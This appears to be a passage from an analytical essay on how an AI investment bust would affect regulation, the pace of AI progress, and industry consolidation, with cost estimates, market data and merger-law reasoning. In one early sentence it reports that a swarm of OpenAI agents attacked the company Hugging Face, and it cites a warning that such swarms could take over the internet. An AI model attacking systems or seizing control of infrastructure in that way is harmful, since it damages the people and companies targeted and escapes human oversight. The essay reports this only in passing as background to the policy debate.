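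Politicians also use growth figures in campaigns. On his way to a rally on October 29, days before the midterm elections, President Trump pointed to the first estimate of third-quarter growth and told reporters that the country was doing "unbelievably well", according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

### The September 2026 calls for a slowdown

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown. Two months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him that weekend. He wrote that competitive pressure did not justify recklessness and asked the government to help with international coordination. Elon Musk also called for a slowdown.

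Shares fell when markets opened on Monday. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) put the Nasdaq's fall at 147 points, well under 1 percent of the index. Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, wrote that a slower build-out could reduce demand for chips and data center construction materials.

Trump replied on social media the same day. He called efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and claimed that only China was happy about it. He wrote that AI needed no guardrails except a strong and smart president. In another post, he said people were worried about AI only because the United States was so far ahead, and added, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" Vice President JD Vance said the administration wanted to regulate carefully. He was suspicious of AI companies begging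 to be regulated, which he compared to a Trojan horse.

Trump's remark about the golden goose is close to Lindblom's argument, but the fall in share prices cannot explain his position. He had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI soon after returning to office in 2025, and did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026. He also believes regulation would help China, and might oppose it for that reason even if the stock market did not react. The episode is better evidence about investors, who sold shares because of an essay and some social media posts, before anyone had proposed a specific law.

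Trump repeated his position in November, when AI shares were falling for other reasons. He told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. He added that the United States opposed any "robust" regulation that would "stifle" the technology, as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reported. The White House has also pushed to limit legal liability for cyberattacks.

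### The reinstatement of Nvidia's chief executive

Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia on November 12 led to a much larger fall in share prices and a much stronger response from the president. The following week, the chair of Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring him back. *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq had lost all its gains for the year by Friday, November 20.

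Trump and his senior officials pressed the board for days to bring Huang back. Vance took a larger role over the weekend, and the commerce and treasury secretaries also helped persuade the directors. Tangermann cites a report that Trump joined a board meeting by phone and scolded the directors. Trump said only that he was "represented" at the meeting (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The board voted unanimously on Sunday night to reinstate Huang, and Nvidia's shares rose 34 percent on Monday.

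Trump had several possible motives. When CNBC asked whether the market fall had influenced him, he answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term." Other accounts give the market more weight. In the opinion column *Trump wanted to rescue the stock market with Huang return*, Gasparino (2026) concluded from interviews with unnamed sources that the sell-off was the main reason. One source said technology and Wall Street executives had spent the weekend calling the White House. The headline of a video accompanying CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) also attributes his campaign to economic concerns, citing officials.

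Trump said he worried that a Chinese company might hire Huang, whom he regards as uniquely talented. He also had personal reasons to be sympathetic. Huang had advised the White House on AI and donated to Trump's ballroom project, and newspapers had once scrutinized Trump's own infidelity. Trump owned Nvidia shares worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025. The White House says outside managers run his investments without his involvement, and Gioino notes that his financial disclosures contain no evidence that he directed the trades.

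Nobody outside the White House can say how much each motive mattered, but Trump soon presented the result as an economic rescue. On December 1 he said he had prevented a "market collapse" (Casiano and Sorace, 2026, *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang*). He said he meant the whole market, not just Nvidia (Eastmoney, 2026, *特朗普再谈黄仁勋回归*).

He may have exaggerated. *It's still Trump's stock market* (Peck, 2026) shows that even after the rebound, Nvidia's shares were 21 percent lower than on November 2 and the Nasdaq 6 percent lower. AI shares fell sharply again in early December. The market might also have recovered under a different chief executive.

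The episode is only indirect evidence about regulation, because reinstating a chief executive is different from blocking a law, but it did involve national security. Nvidia's directors asked whether Huang's return would be a risk, and the administration assured them it would not, even though the government had been investigating whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence and helped smuggle chips.

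Investors noticed the president's response, and Peck reports that some again believe in the "Trump put", the idea that Trump will act to support the stock market when it falls. The name comes from the put option, a contract that limits an investor's losses. Investors who expect the government to protect them have less reason to be cautious, so the boom can grow larger.

Weak regulation may have a similar effect. In *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble*, Sinha (2025) argues that sensible rules would restrain unrealistic valuations. If so, a government that avoids regulating AI for the sake of the economy makes the economy more dependent on AI, which makes regulation even harder. But Sinha offers little direct evidence that deregulation raised AI share prices, and cheap credit and fast-growing revenue could explain much of the boom.

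### Governments that regulated during the boom

The European Union is the most obvious counterexample. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect while AI investment was at a record high. But most frontier developers are American, so Europe has less investment and less stock market wealth to lose. Even so, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, partly to help European companies compete.

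California fits Lindblom's argument less well. Many of the leading AI companies have their headquarters there, yet in September 2025 the state passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law that December. A year before signing California's law, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Dependence on the industry may have made California's rules milder but did not prevent them.

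Congress has also refused to stop the states from regulating. Sinha recounts that in May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban before the bill became law.

The Trump administration has restricted the industry when national security was at stake. In November 2026, days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule on data centers in five countries: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies running data centers there would need an American license before they could supply customers with advanced chips. The rule was meant to keep Chinese companies from using the chips remotely. The department issued it while Nvidia's shares were falling, even though it could reduce the company's sales. Lawmakers who wanted a tougher policy on China had gained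 influence from the Huang scandal. This suggests that fear of China can outweigh fear of a falling stock market, and that Trump's opposition to regulation applies mainly to safety rules.

Public opinion gives politicians a reason to regulate. In a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Boak reports that many voters also opposed new data centers and worried about jobs and children's education, which made AI a political problem for Trump before the midterms, in which his party lost badly.

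These polls don't measure how many people would accept a fall in their retirement savings to slow AI development. A voter may want this and still punish a government for a recession. Opposition to a particular data center is easier to act on, because the people who object live nearby, while most of the shareholders who benefit live elsewhere. This may be why resistance has been strong in towns and some states but weak in the White House.

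### Whether a bust would remove the reluctance

After a bust, a government would have less AI investment to lose. In *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977), the sociologist Fred Block argued that during a depression, when investment has already collapsed, companies can no longer do much harm by withdrawing it, so governments are freer to pass reforms that companies dislike. A bust limited to the AI sector could have this effect on AI policy, because share prices would already be low and a new safety rule would be unlikely to cause the next recession.

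But a recession also makes governments more eager for investment to return. During the downturns of 1974–75 and 1980–83, critics in many countries attacked redistributive policies as obstacles to competing in world markets. AI companies could make the same argument about safety rules. They could offer to restart construction and rehire workers if the government did not regulate them, and a government facing high unemployment might agree.

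The events of November 2026 suggest that governments become more reluctant to regulate AI when share prices are falling. Trump became more involved in protecting Nvidia as its shares fell, and *Trump Says He "Stopped A Market Collapse"* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that senior White House officials now think a government stake in the company deserves serious attention. If the government bought shares, it would lose money directly whenever a new rule reduced Nvidia's profits.

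Early in a bust, when officials still hope to stop the downturn, governments are therefore likely to be most reluctant to regulate AI. They could become less reluctant later, once investors have taken their losses and voters want someone to blame. An economy-wide crash would make voters angrier than a bust confined to one sector, but it would also make the government more desperate for growth. Neither kind of bust would remove the fear of China, and a government that thought the bust had weakened its own developers might be even less willing to restrain them.

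## How much a loss of funding would slow AI progress

A bust would give governments and safety researchers more time only if it slowed AI progress. Developers that lost their funding would stop ordering chips, but they would keep the chips they already had, many of their researchers, and everything those researchers had learned.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of the compute used to train a model and the developer's efficiency in using it. Researchers raise that efficiency by finding better algorithms, which they test in experiments that also need compute. AI models increasingly help with this work. A bust could therefore reduce the supply of new chips, the pace of algorithmic discovery, the number of researchers or the help they get from AI, and it would affect some of these much sooner than others.

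### How fast a bust would reach each input

A developer can dismiss researchers within weeks. It pays them partly in shares, so a falling share price cuts their pay even if they keep their jobs. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht expects developers to lose some talent in a crash, but not much, because many researchers care more about the mission than the money. Some who left would also join a competitor and continue the same work.

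A loss of funding would take time to affect the supply of computing power, because companies tend to finish data centers that are nearly complete. Total capacity would also keep growing after chip purchases fell. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. If sales had grown steadily at that rate, one more year of sales at the current level would nearly double all the capacity sold so far. If purchases instead fell to half that level and stayed there, capacity would still grow by about 46 percent in the first year, ignoring chips that wear out.

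A bust can slow the discovery of new algorithms, but researchers would keep the ones they have already found. Trained models can also go on writing research code without new investment, but they need chips to run on. A developer short of chips would have to choose between running AI assistants, running experiments and serving customers.

### A worked illustration

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast algorithms improve. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and assumed that

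capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gets from more compute, and b is the quality of the developer's algorithms. A comparison of models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

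If training compute grows as fast as chip sales, and gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, as Hernandez and Brown (2020) observed in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, then effective compute grows 2.5 × 6 = 15-fold a year. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The table shows how much progress slows when parts of that growth stop. It uses a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling as an equal step, because capability tends to rise by a similar amount with each doubling.

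| Case | Yearly growth from hardware | Yearly growth from algorithms | Combined growth | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom continues | 2.5× | 6× | 15× | none |
| Chip purchases fall by half | 1.46× | 6× | 8.8× | about a fifth |
| Hardware stops growing | 1× | 6× | 6× | about a third |
| Hardware stops growing and algorithms improve at half their logarithmic rate | 1× | 2.4× | 2.4× | about two-thirds |

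The sixfold figure for yearly algorithmic improvement is the weakest part of this estimate. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 to 50, mainly because their three families of models imply different values of k. Stopping hardware growth would stop progress altogether if algorithms contributed nothing, but would slow it by only a fifth if they improved 50-fold a year.

Ho and colleagues also estimate directly that capability rose by 0.55 units a year and would have risen by about 0.3 if training compute had stayed fixed, a slowdown of about 45 percent. This is larger than the one-third slowdown in the table because their figures imply that frontier training compute was growing roughly 4.5-fold a year, faster than chip sales are growing now. In an appendix to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about two-thirds of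 progress comes from algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, which matches the table.

### How far better algorithms depend on compute

Some frontier models need relatively little compute to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even without much larger training runs (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

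"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

A company of Anthropic's size could afford such a training run even in a bad year. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $140 million. Even if the real cost were several times higher, it would be a small part of Anthropic's research spending. Much of the company's research computing probably goes to experiments, failed runs and AI assistants, and a bust would threaten those instead. Kaplan thinks compute may still be the most important resource in AI research.

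Greenblatt offers a formula for how experiments matter:

speed of algorithmic progress = (research labor)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If a developer keeps its researchers but loses half its experiment compute, its algorithms improve about 27 percent more slowly. Greenblatt considers exponents on compute from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, which would put the slowdown between 19 and 38 percent. If the developer also loses half its researchers, algorithmic progress runs at half speed, as in the last row of the table. These exponents are informed guesses, and the formula doesn't account for good ideas getting harder to find. Cotra explains that growth in both researchers and compute has made up for this so far. If both merely stopped growing, algorithmic progress would continue at first and then fade, so half speed is more plausible late in a long bust than in its first months.

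The table also treats algorithms and hardware as independent, which they may not be. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured algorithmic gain might come from a few methods that help more as training runs get larger. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If those gains multiply, efficiency improved only about 1.9 times a year.

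That is far below sixfold, but their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and did not include the later stages of training or developers' secret methods. If the gap exists partly because some methods work best at scale, freezing the size of training runs would also stop some of what Ho and colleagues count as algorithmic progress. Data is also important, and developers often have to pay for good data, so they might cut that expense too.

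AI assistance could make up for some of the lost compute. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

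*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that compute then accounts for part of the acceleration. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure did grow, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). But steady growth in spending would not by itself explain a sudden acceleration. If Tadepalli is right, freezing research compute would remove much of the recent acceleration, but if METR is right, most of it could survive a bust, as long as there were still chips to run the AI assistants.

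An older dispute concerns how much further AI assistance could speed up progress with a fixed supply of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies a standard economic formula in which labor can only partly replace equipment. With estimates from other industries, the formula implies that even unlimited research labor could make algorithms improve at most 2 to 100 times as fast, depending on the estimate. An estimate from American manufacturing gives a limit of about six times.

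Forethought's note argues that the limit is probably higher in AI, because better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a model needs half the compute, they can test twice as many ideas. Algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past decade, even though the world can now run fewer experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because those runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. This is evidence against the objection that only experiments of that size are informative. It suggests that a shortage of chips would not stop progress, though it could still slow it considerably. Experts still disagree widely about how much software progress depends on compute, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes.

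### Whether developers already have the compute they need

Leicht thinks a crash would not stop progress toward advanced AI. Soon after GPT-5's release in 2025, he argued that investors had committed most of the money for the next few years of data centers. He said that all the compute needed for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was arguably "already in the pipeline." He accepted that a crash would reduce developers' access to compute.

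Companies have built and ordered far more since then, and Kaplan's disclosure also supports Leicht's case, because it means existing data centers can train many more models as good as today's. The possibility of very fast progress supports it too. Cotra calculates that, on a naive extrapolation, the acceleration at Anthropic would lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year if it kept compounding. On that schedule, a bust that began in 2027 would come too late to matter much.

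But a company that commits to buying compute still has to find the money. Anthropic's commitments through 2030 average more than $100 billion a year, which is more than its current yearly sales. The cash it had when it filed to go public would cover little more than a year of those payments, so it can meet its commitments only if its sales keep growing or investors give it more money. Suppliers can fail too, and a neocloud that goes bankrupt may never finish the data center it promised.

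Existing contracts also would not sustain the current rate of growth for long. Compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI (You). Another year at that pace would raise Anthropic's spending from about $40 billion a year to $160 billion, well above the annual average it has committed to. If advanced AI needs several more years of such growth, developers will need capital that nobody has yet promised them.

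Leicht's claim is convincing for a bust confined to the AI sector, in which the hyperscalers stay profitable and honor their contracts. It is much weaker for an economy-wide crash, when lenders and customers would be in trouble at the same time. Either way, the chips already installed would remain usable, whoever ended up owning them. They would probably be enough to keep AI improving, but more slowly than during the boom.

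### What a slowdown would mean for safety

Based on the table's figures, progress that takes two years during the boom would take three if hardware stopped growing, and six if algorithms also improved at half their usual rate. But a bust might be shorter than that. A two-year bust would delay AI by about 8 months in the milder case and 16 months in the more severe one. Developers could make up part of the delay when funding returned by quickly applying two years of algorithmic improvements to larger training runs.

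A delay of 8 to 16 months would help safety researchers who were close to a result, if they still had salaries and compute. It could also help lawmakers who had a bill ready. California took about a year to replace a vetoed AI safety bill with a milder law, while the European Union took more than five years from proposing its AI Act to gaining the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

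Laws that cover only models trained above a compute threshold would also stay useful for longer. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a developer can match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with a tenth of that compute after about 15 months. At half that rate, it takes about 31 months. IT之家 reports that McCandlish already considers a threshold of 10²⁶ too high, because it misses some capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. Even in a bust, then, the higher threshold could still miss dangerous models.

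A developer short of money might also move chips from research to serving paying customers. Anthropic, for example, spends far more on computing for research than on serving customers, so it could move many. A developer would do this if investors pulled out while demand stayed strong, and its research would then slow more than its total compute suggested. If customers left instead, the developer would have idle chips that it had to pay for anyway. It could use them for research at little extra cost, so its models might keep improving even as its revenue fell.

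Regulators would need to know which of these was happening. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic designed this measure of compute use to support a coordinated slowdown, but it would be just as useful in a bust if developers kept reporting it while short of money.

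## Which firms would survive a bust, and what fewer competitors would mean for safety

A company that earns its money from advertising or office software could still pay its researchers if it lost every AI investor, while one that depends on borrowed money might last a few months. A bust would therefore change who owns the remaining AI developers as well as how many there are.

### How long each kind of company could last

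The hyperscalers are stronger than their free cash flow makes them look. Free cash flow, the cash a company's business brings in minus its capital expenditure, was negative at three of the four largest in the third quarter of 2026. The cash flow figures below come from Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), and the spending plans come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
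|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |

These companies chose to spend the money, and most of them could stop. Meta's business brought in about $32.8 billion that quarter and its capital expenditure was $34.9 billion, so without new data centers it would have had a large surplus. A hyperscaler would still have to pay for signed leases and chip orders for a while, but it could do without new investors as long as people kept buying its advertising and cloud services. Oracle is the weakest of the group, because its older businesses earn less and it has borrowed heavily to build for OpenAI.

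OpenAI has no older business to fall back on. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts its cash burn at $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites an unnamed source who said the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last about three years at the forecast rate.

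But the forecast assumes that revenue will triple to about $105 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). If revenue stayed at its present rate of $50 billion a year and OpenAI spent what it planned, it would burn $95 billion a year and run out of money in about 16 months. OpenAI could cut its spending, but it has computing commitments of $750 billion through 2030 (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026*). It is already struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, and borrowing is expensive because it has no credit rating.

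Anthropic is in better shape. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company took in about $3.45 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. It had $131 billion when it filed its S-1, and its share sale in November raised more than $100 billion, bringing its cash to roughly $230 billion. Its third-quarter operating loss is trivial by comparison, but Tully puts the computing contracts it cannot cancel at $441 billion, nearly twice its cash.

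Neoclouds such as CoreWeave would run out of cash soonest in a bust. CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September, and its third-quarter interest costs were $846 million, about four times its operating income of $207 million (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Global Data Center Hub (2026) calculates in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* that the company was $7.5 billion short that quarter after paying for equipment. CoreWeave expects customers to pay it about $9 billion in advance over the next three months. If lenders stopped lending, that would cover the shortfall for less than four months at the third-quarter pace.

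CoreWeave could stop building, but then it would lose the income its lenders are counting on. It has contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power but has switched on only about 1.7, and much of its $132.5 billion in contracted future revenue depends on the remainder. It also has to deliver computing on schedule to earn the advances from its customers. Scarcity has helped so far. CoreWeave's managers said that older chips cost customers 30 to 50 percent more than in the previous quarter. But by early December, The Information was reporting unsold servers and falling rental rates.

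Nvidia would lose sales long before it ran out of money. It made a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 25, and 93 percent of its revenue came from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). More than half of that data center revenue came from hyperscalers. The danger for Nvidia is its commitments to buy supplies, which have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion in a quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's products now cost about $29 billion a quarter to make, so it has committed to more than three years of supplies at the current rate. Its promises to customers bring the total to $540 billion, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

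### The share prices of September 14, 2026

Share prices reflected some of these differences on the Monday after Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown. By late morning, among chip companies, Nvidia was down more than 3 percent, and Intel, AMD and Marvell were down between 5 and 6 percent. Alphabet was up almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent, while Amazon was down about 1.6 percent. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported these changes and asked analysts to explain them.

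Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson argued that a slowdown in AI progress would hurt the sellers of chips and rented computing far more than the hyperscalers, which could stop adding data centers and collect returns on the ones they had. Amazon did something similar after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and its cash flow surged. Luria doubted that a slowdown had begun, though, because no developer had announced a halt to training.

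Dan Ives, another technology analyst, thought spending was in no danger. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, he wrote, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and China would not slow down at all. Meta's rise fits both explanations, since investors may have expected it to save money or to gain on its rivals.

Oil also passed $108 a barrel that day, the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5 percent, and traders increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Higher rates hurt companies with heavy debts, and nervous investors often move their money into companies with plenty of cash. Either effect could have produced much of the same split without any talk of a slowdown.

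A slowdown for safety would also differ from a bust. Luria's argument depends on customers continuing to pay for existing data centers. In a bust that began with falling demand, hyperscalers would save on construction but also lose cloud sales. The evidence that neoclouds are weak is more consistent. They came under pressure on September 14, and when reports of OpenAI's flat revenue came out on December 4, CoreWeave's shares fell 12 percent, a larger drop than Nvidia's.

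### How the industry would consolidate

Industries often lose most of their companies without a crash. The United States had more than 270 carmakers in 1909 and fewer than a dozen by the early 1940s, although people were buying far more cars. Klepper (1996), in *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle*, explained such shakeouts by arguing that larger companies gain more from research. Suppose a $1 billion project makes AI models 10 percent cheaper to run. It saves $2 billion a year for a developer that spends $20 billion on running them, but only $200 million for one that spends $2 billion. The larger company does the research and lowers its prices, and smaller companies eventually leave the market.

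Experience in a related industry also helps firms survive. Klepper and Simons (2000) found in *Dominance by Birthright* that American television makers that had started out in radio lasted longer and innovated more than other entrants. Hyperscalers, which had data centers and business customers before the boom, have a similar advantage.

A shortage of credit favors firms with less debt, which aren't always the most efficient. After Congress deregulated trucking in 1980, carriers with heavy debts were less likely to survive even when they were just as efficient, as Zingales (1998) showed in *Survival of the Fittest or the Fattest?* A well-run but heavily indebted neocloud could likewise fail while a mediocre division of a hyperscaler survived. The dot-com bust was also hard on new firms. Ramzanali notes that of the 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies founded around that time, 4,800 had disappeared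 by mid-2003.

A company in trouble can merge with a richer one. Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI, merged with SpaceX in early 2026, and some observers saw the deal as a rescue. Commentators in ITPro's *What might cause the 'AI bubble' to burst* (2026) expect the technology giants to buy the best technology from failed startups. The giants can also buy AI companies before a bust. In November, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open AI models.

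A buyer can also hire a company's staff without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI, including two of its founders, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Deals like this can escape merger review because the smaller company still legally exists. British regulators treated this one as a merger anyway, but cleared it.

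If nobody wants to buy the company, its creditors may end up owning it. WorldCom, an American telephone company, went bankrupt in 2002 and kept operating while a court reduced its debts. Its creditors became its owners, and Verizon bought it in 2006. An AI company's creditors could likewise take over its data centers, but they could not stop its researchers from leaving.

American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, with an exception for failing firms that the Supreme Court recognized in 1930. Under the *Merger Guidelines* that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023, the companies have to show that:

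- the weaker company faces a grave probability of failure;
- it has little or no prospect of recovering through a bankruptcy reorganization;
- it has looked in good faith for other buyers and found none that would do less harm to competition.

Courts rarely accept this defense. Many struggling companies could reorganize, and any offer above the liquidation value of the assets counts as a reasonable alternative.

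Merger law would make some buyers much likelier than others. Ramzanali cites 2025 estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, itself an Anthropic shareholder, that give Anthropic 40 percent of revenue from foundation models (the general-purpose models behind AI products), OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Regulators measure concentration by adding up the squares of all the market shares. These three alone contribute

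40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770,

and the guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. If Google bought OpenAI, the total would rise by 2 × 27 × 21 = 1,134. Regulators presume that a merger is harmful in such a market if it adds more than 100.

Selling OpenAI to Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia would concentrate the model market far less than a merger with a rival developer, because these companies have small shares of that market. Regulators could still object that the buyer might deny computing power to rival developers, but that is harder to prove. The law would therefore tend to push a failing developer toward a company that sells computing power. More separate developers would survive than if rivals merged, but fewer of them would be independent.

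### Why fewer developers might be safer

A regulator can know each company better if it watches three rather than ten. If developers monitor each other, five of them need ten two-way arrangements, while three need only three. There would also be fewer companies that could block an industry-wide agreement. This matters because Anthropic, as Mowshowitz reads its plans, will not slow down alone.

Economists use a simple model to show why small groups find agreements easier to keep. Suppose n equal developers agree to hold back and share a yearly profit of 1. A developer that breaks the agreement gets the whole profit for one year and nothing afterward, because cooperation ends. Let δ be how much a developer values next year's profit relative to this year's. Keeping the agreement forever is worth 1/n × 1/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 1. A developer therefore keeps the agreement if

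δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With two developers, δ must be at least 0.5. With five, it must be at least 0.8.

The model is too optimistic for AI, because a developer that cheated and got far enough ahead might never have to fear its rivals again. It also assumes that the others notice the cheating within a year. And competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, so developers might need government approval before agreeing to slow down.

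The formula also suggests that agreements would be hardest to keep during the shakeout. A company that may not survive the year has little reason to care about later years, so its δ is low. There is some evidence for this from airlines. *Firm Financial Condition and Airline Price Wars* (Busse 2002) found that airlines in poor financial condition were more likely to start price wars. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) found that less profitable American airlines had more accidents, especially if they were small. AI companies face weaker safety rules than airlines do, so they may be more tempted to cut corners. The period when several developers are fighting to survive could therefore be more dangerous than the crowded boom before it.

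In race models, a bust that drove out the weak companies would reduce corner-cutting, because the best team usually has a longer lead when there are fewer teams. The benefit would be small if two evenly matched developers remained.

### Why concentration might be worse

The survivors would have more political power. If hospitals, banks and armed forces all relied on one or two companies' models, a regulator could hardly order one of them to switch a model off. A few large companies can also organize lobbying more easily, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), because each gets a large share of the benefit. In a more varied industry, a company may support a rule that others oppose, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it endorsed California's AI safety law while technology trade groups opposed it.

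Outsiders might also learn less if there were fewer companies. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the faults they found, which they could not have done as divisions of one company. Anthropic's securities filing also gave the public hundreds of pages on its finances and risks. If a hyperscaler bought the company, most of that information would disappear into the accounts of a much larger business. Employees who wanted to report a danger would have fewer places to work afterward. Having fewer companies makes monitoring easier only if the regulator has a right to inspect them, and it would be better to have that right before the industry shrank.

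The companies most likely to survive a bust do not have the best safety records. In its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI each a D. Google and Meta, which have the most income from other businesses, did worse than Anthropic and OpenAI, which relied on investors. These grades are more than a year old, and they partly measure how much a company publishes.

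Anthropic's finances have improved since then, and it could now probably outlast OpenAI. Smaller companies with a safety mission are much more vulnerable to a bust. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligent system. A company with that plan depends entirely on its investors' willingness to keep funding it.

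A developer's safety commitments might not survive its sale. Anthropic's founders and its trust together have enough votes to resist an unwanted takeover. But in bankruptcy, a court can approve a sale of the company's assets without a shareholder vote, and the buyer would not have to keep the trust.

### Separating developers from data center owners

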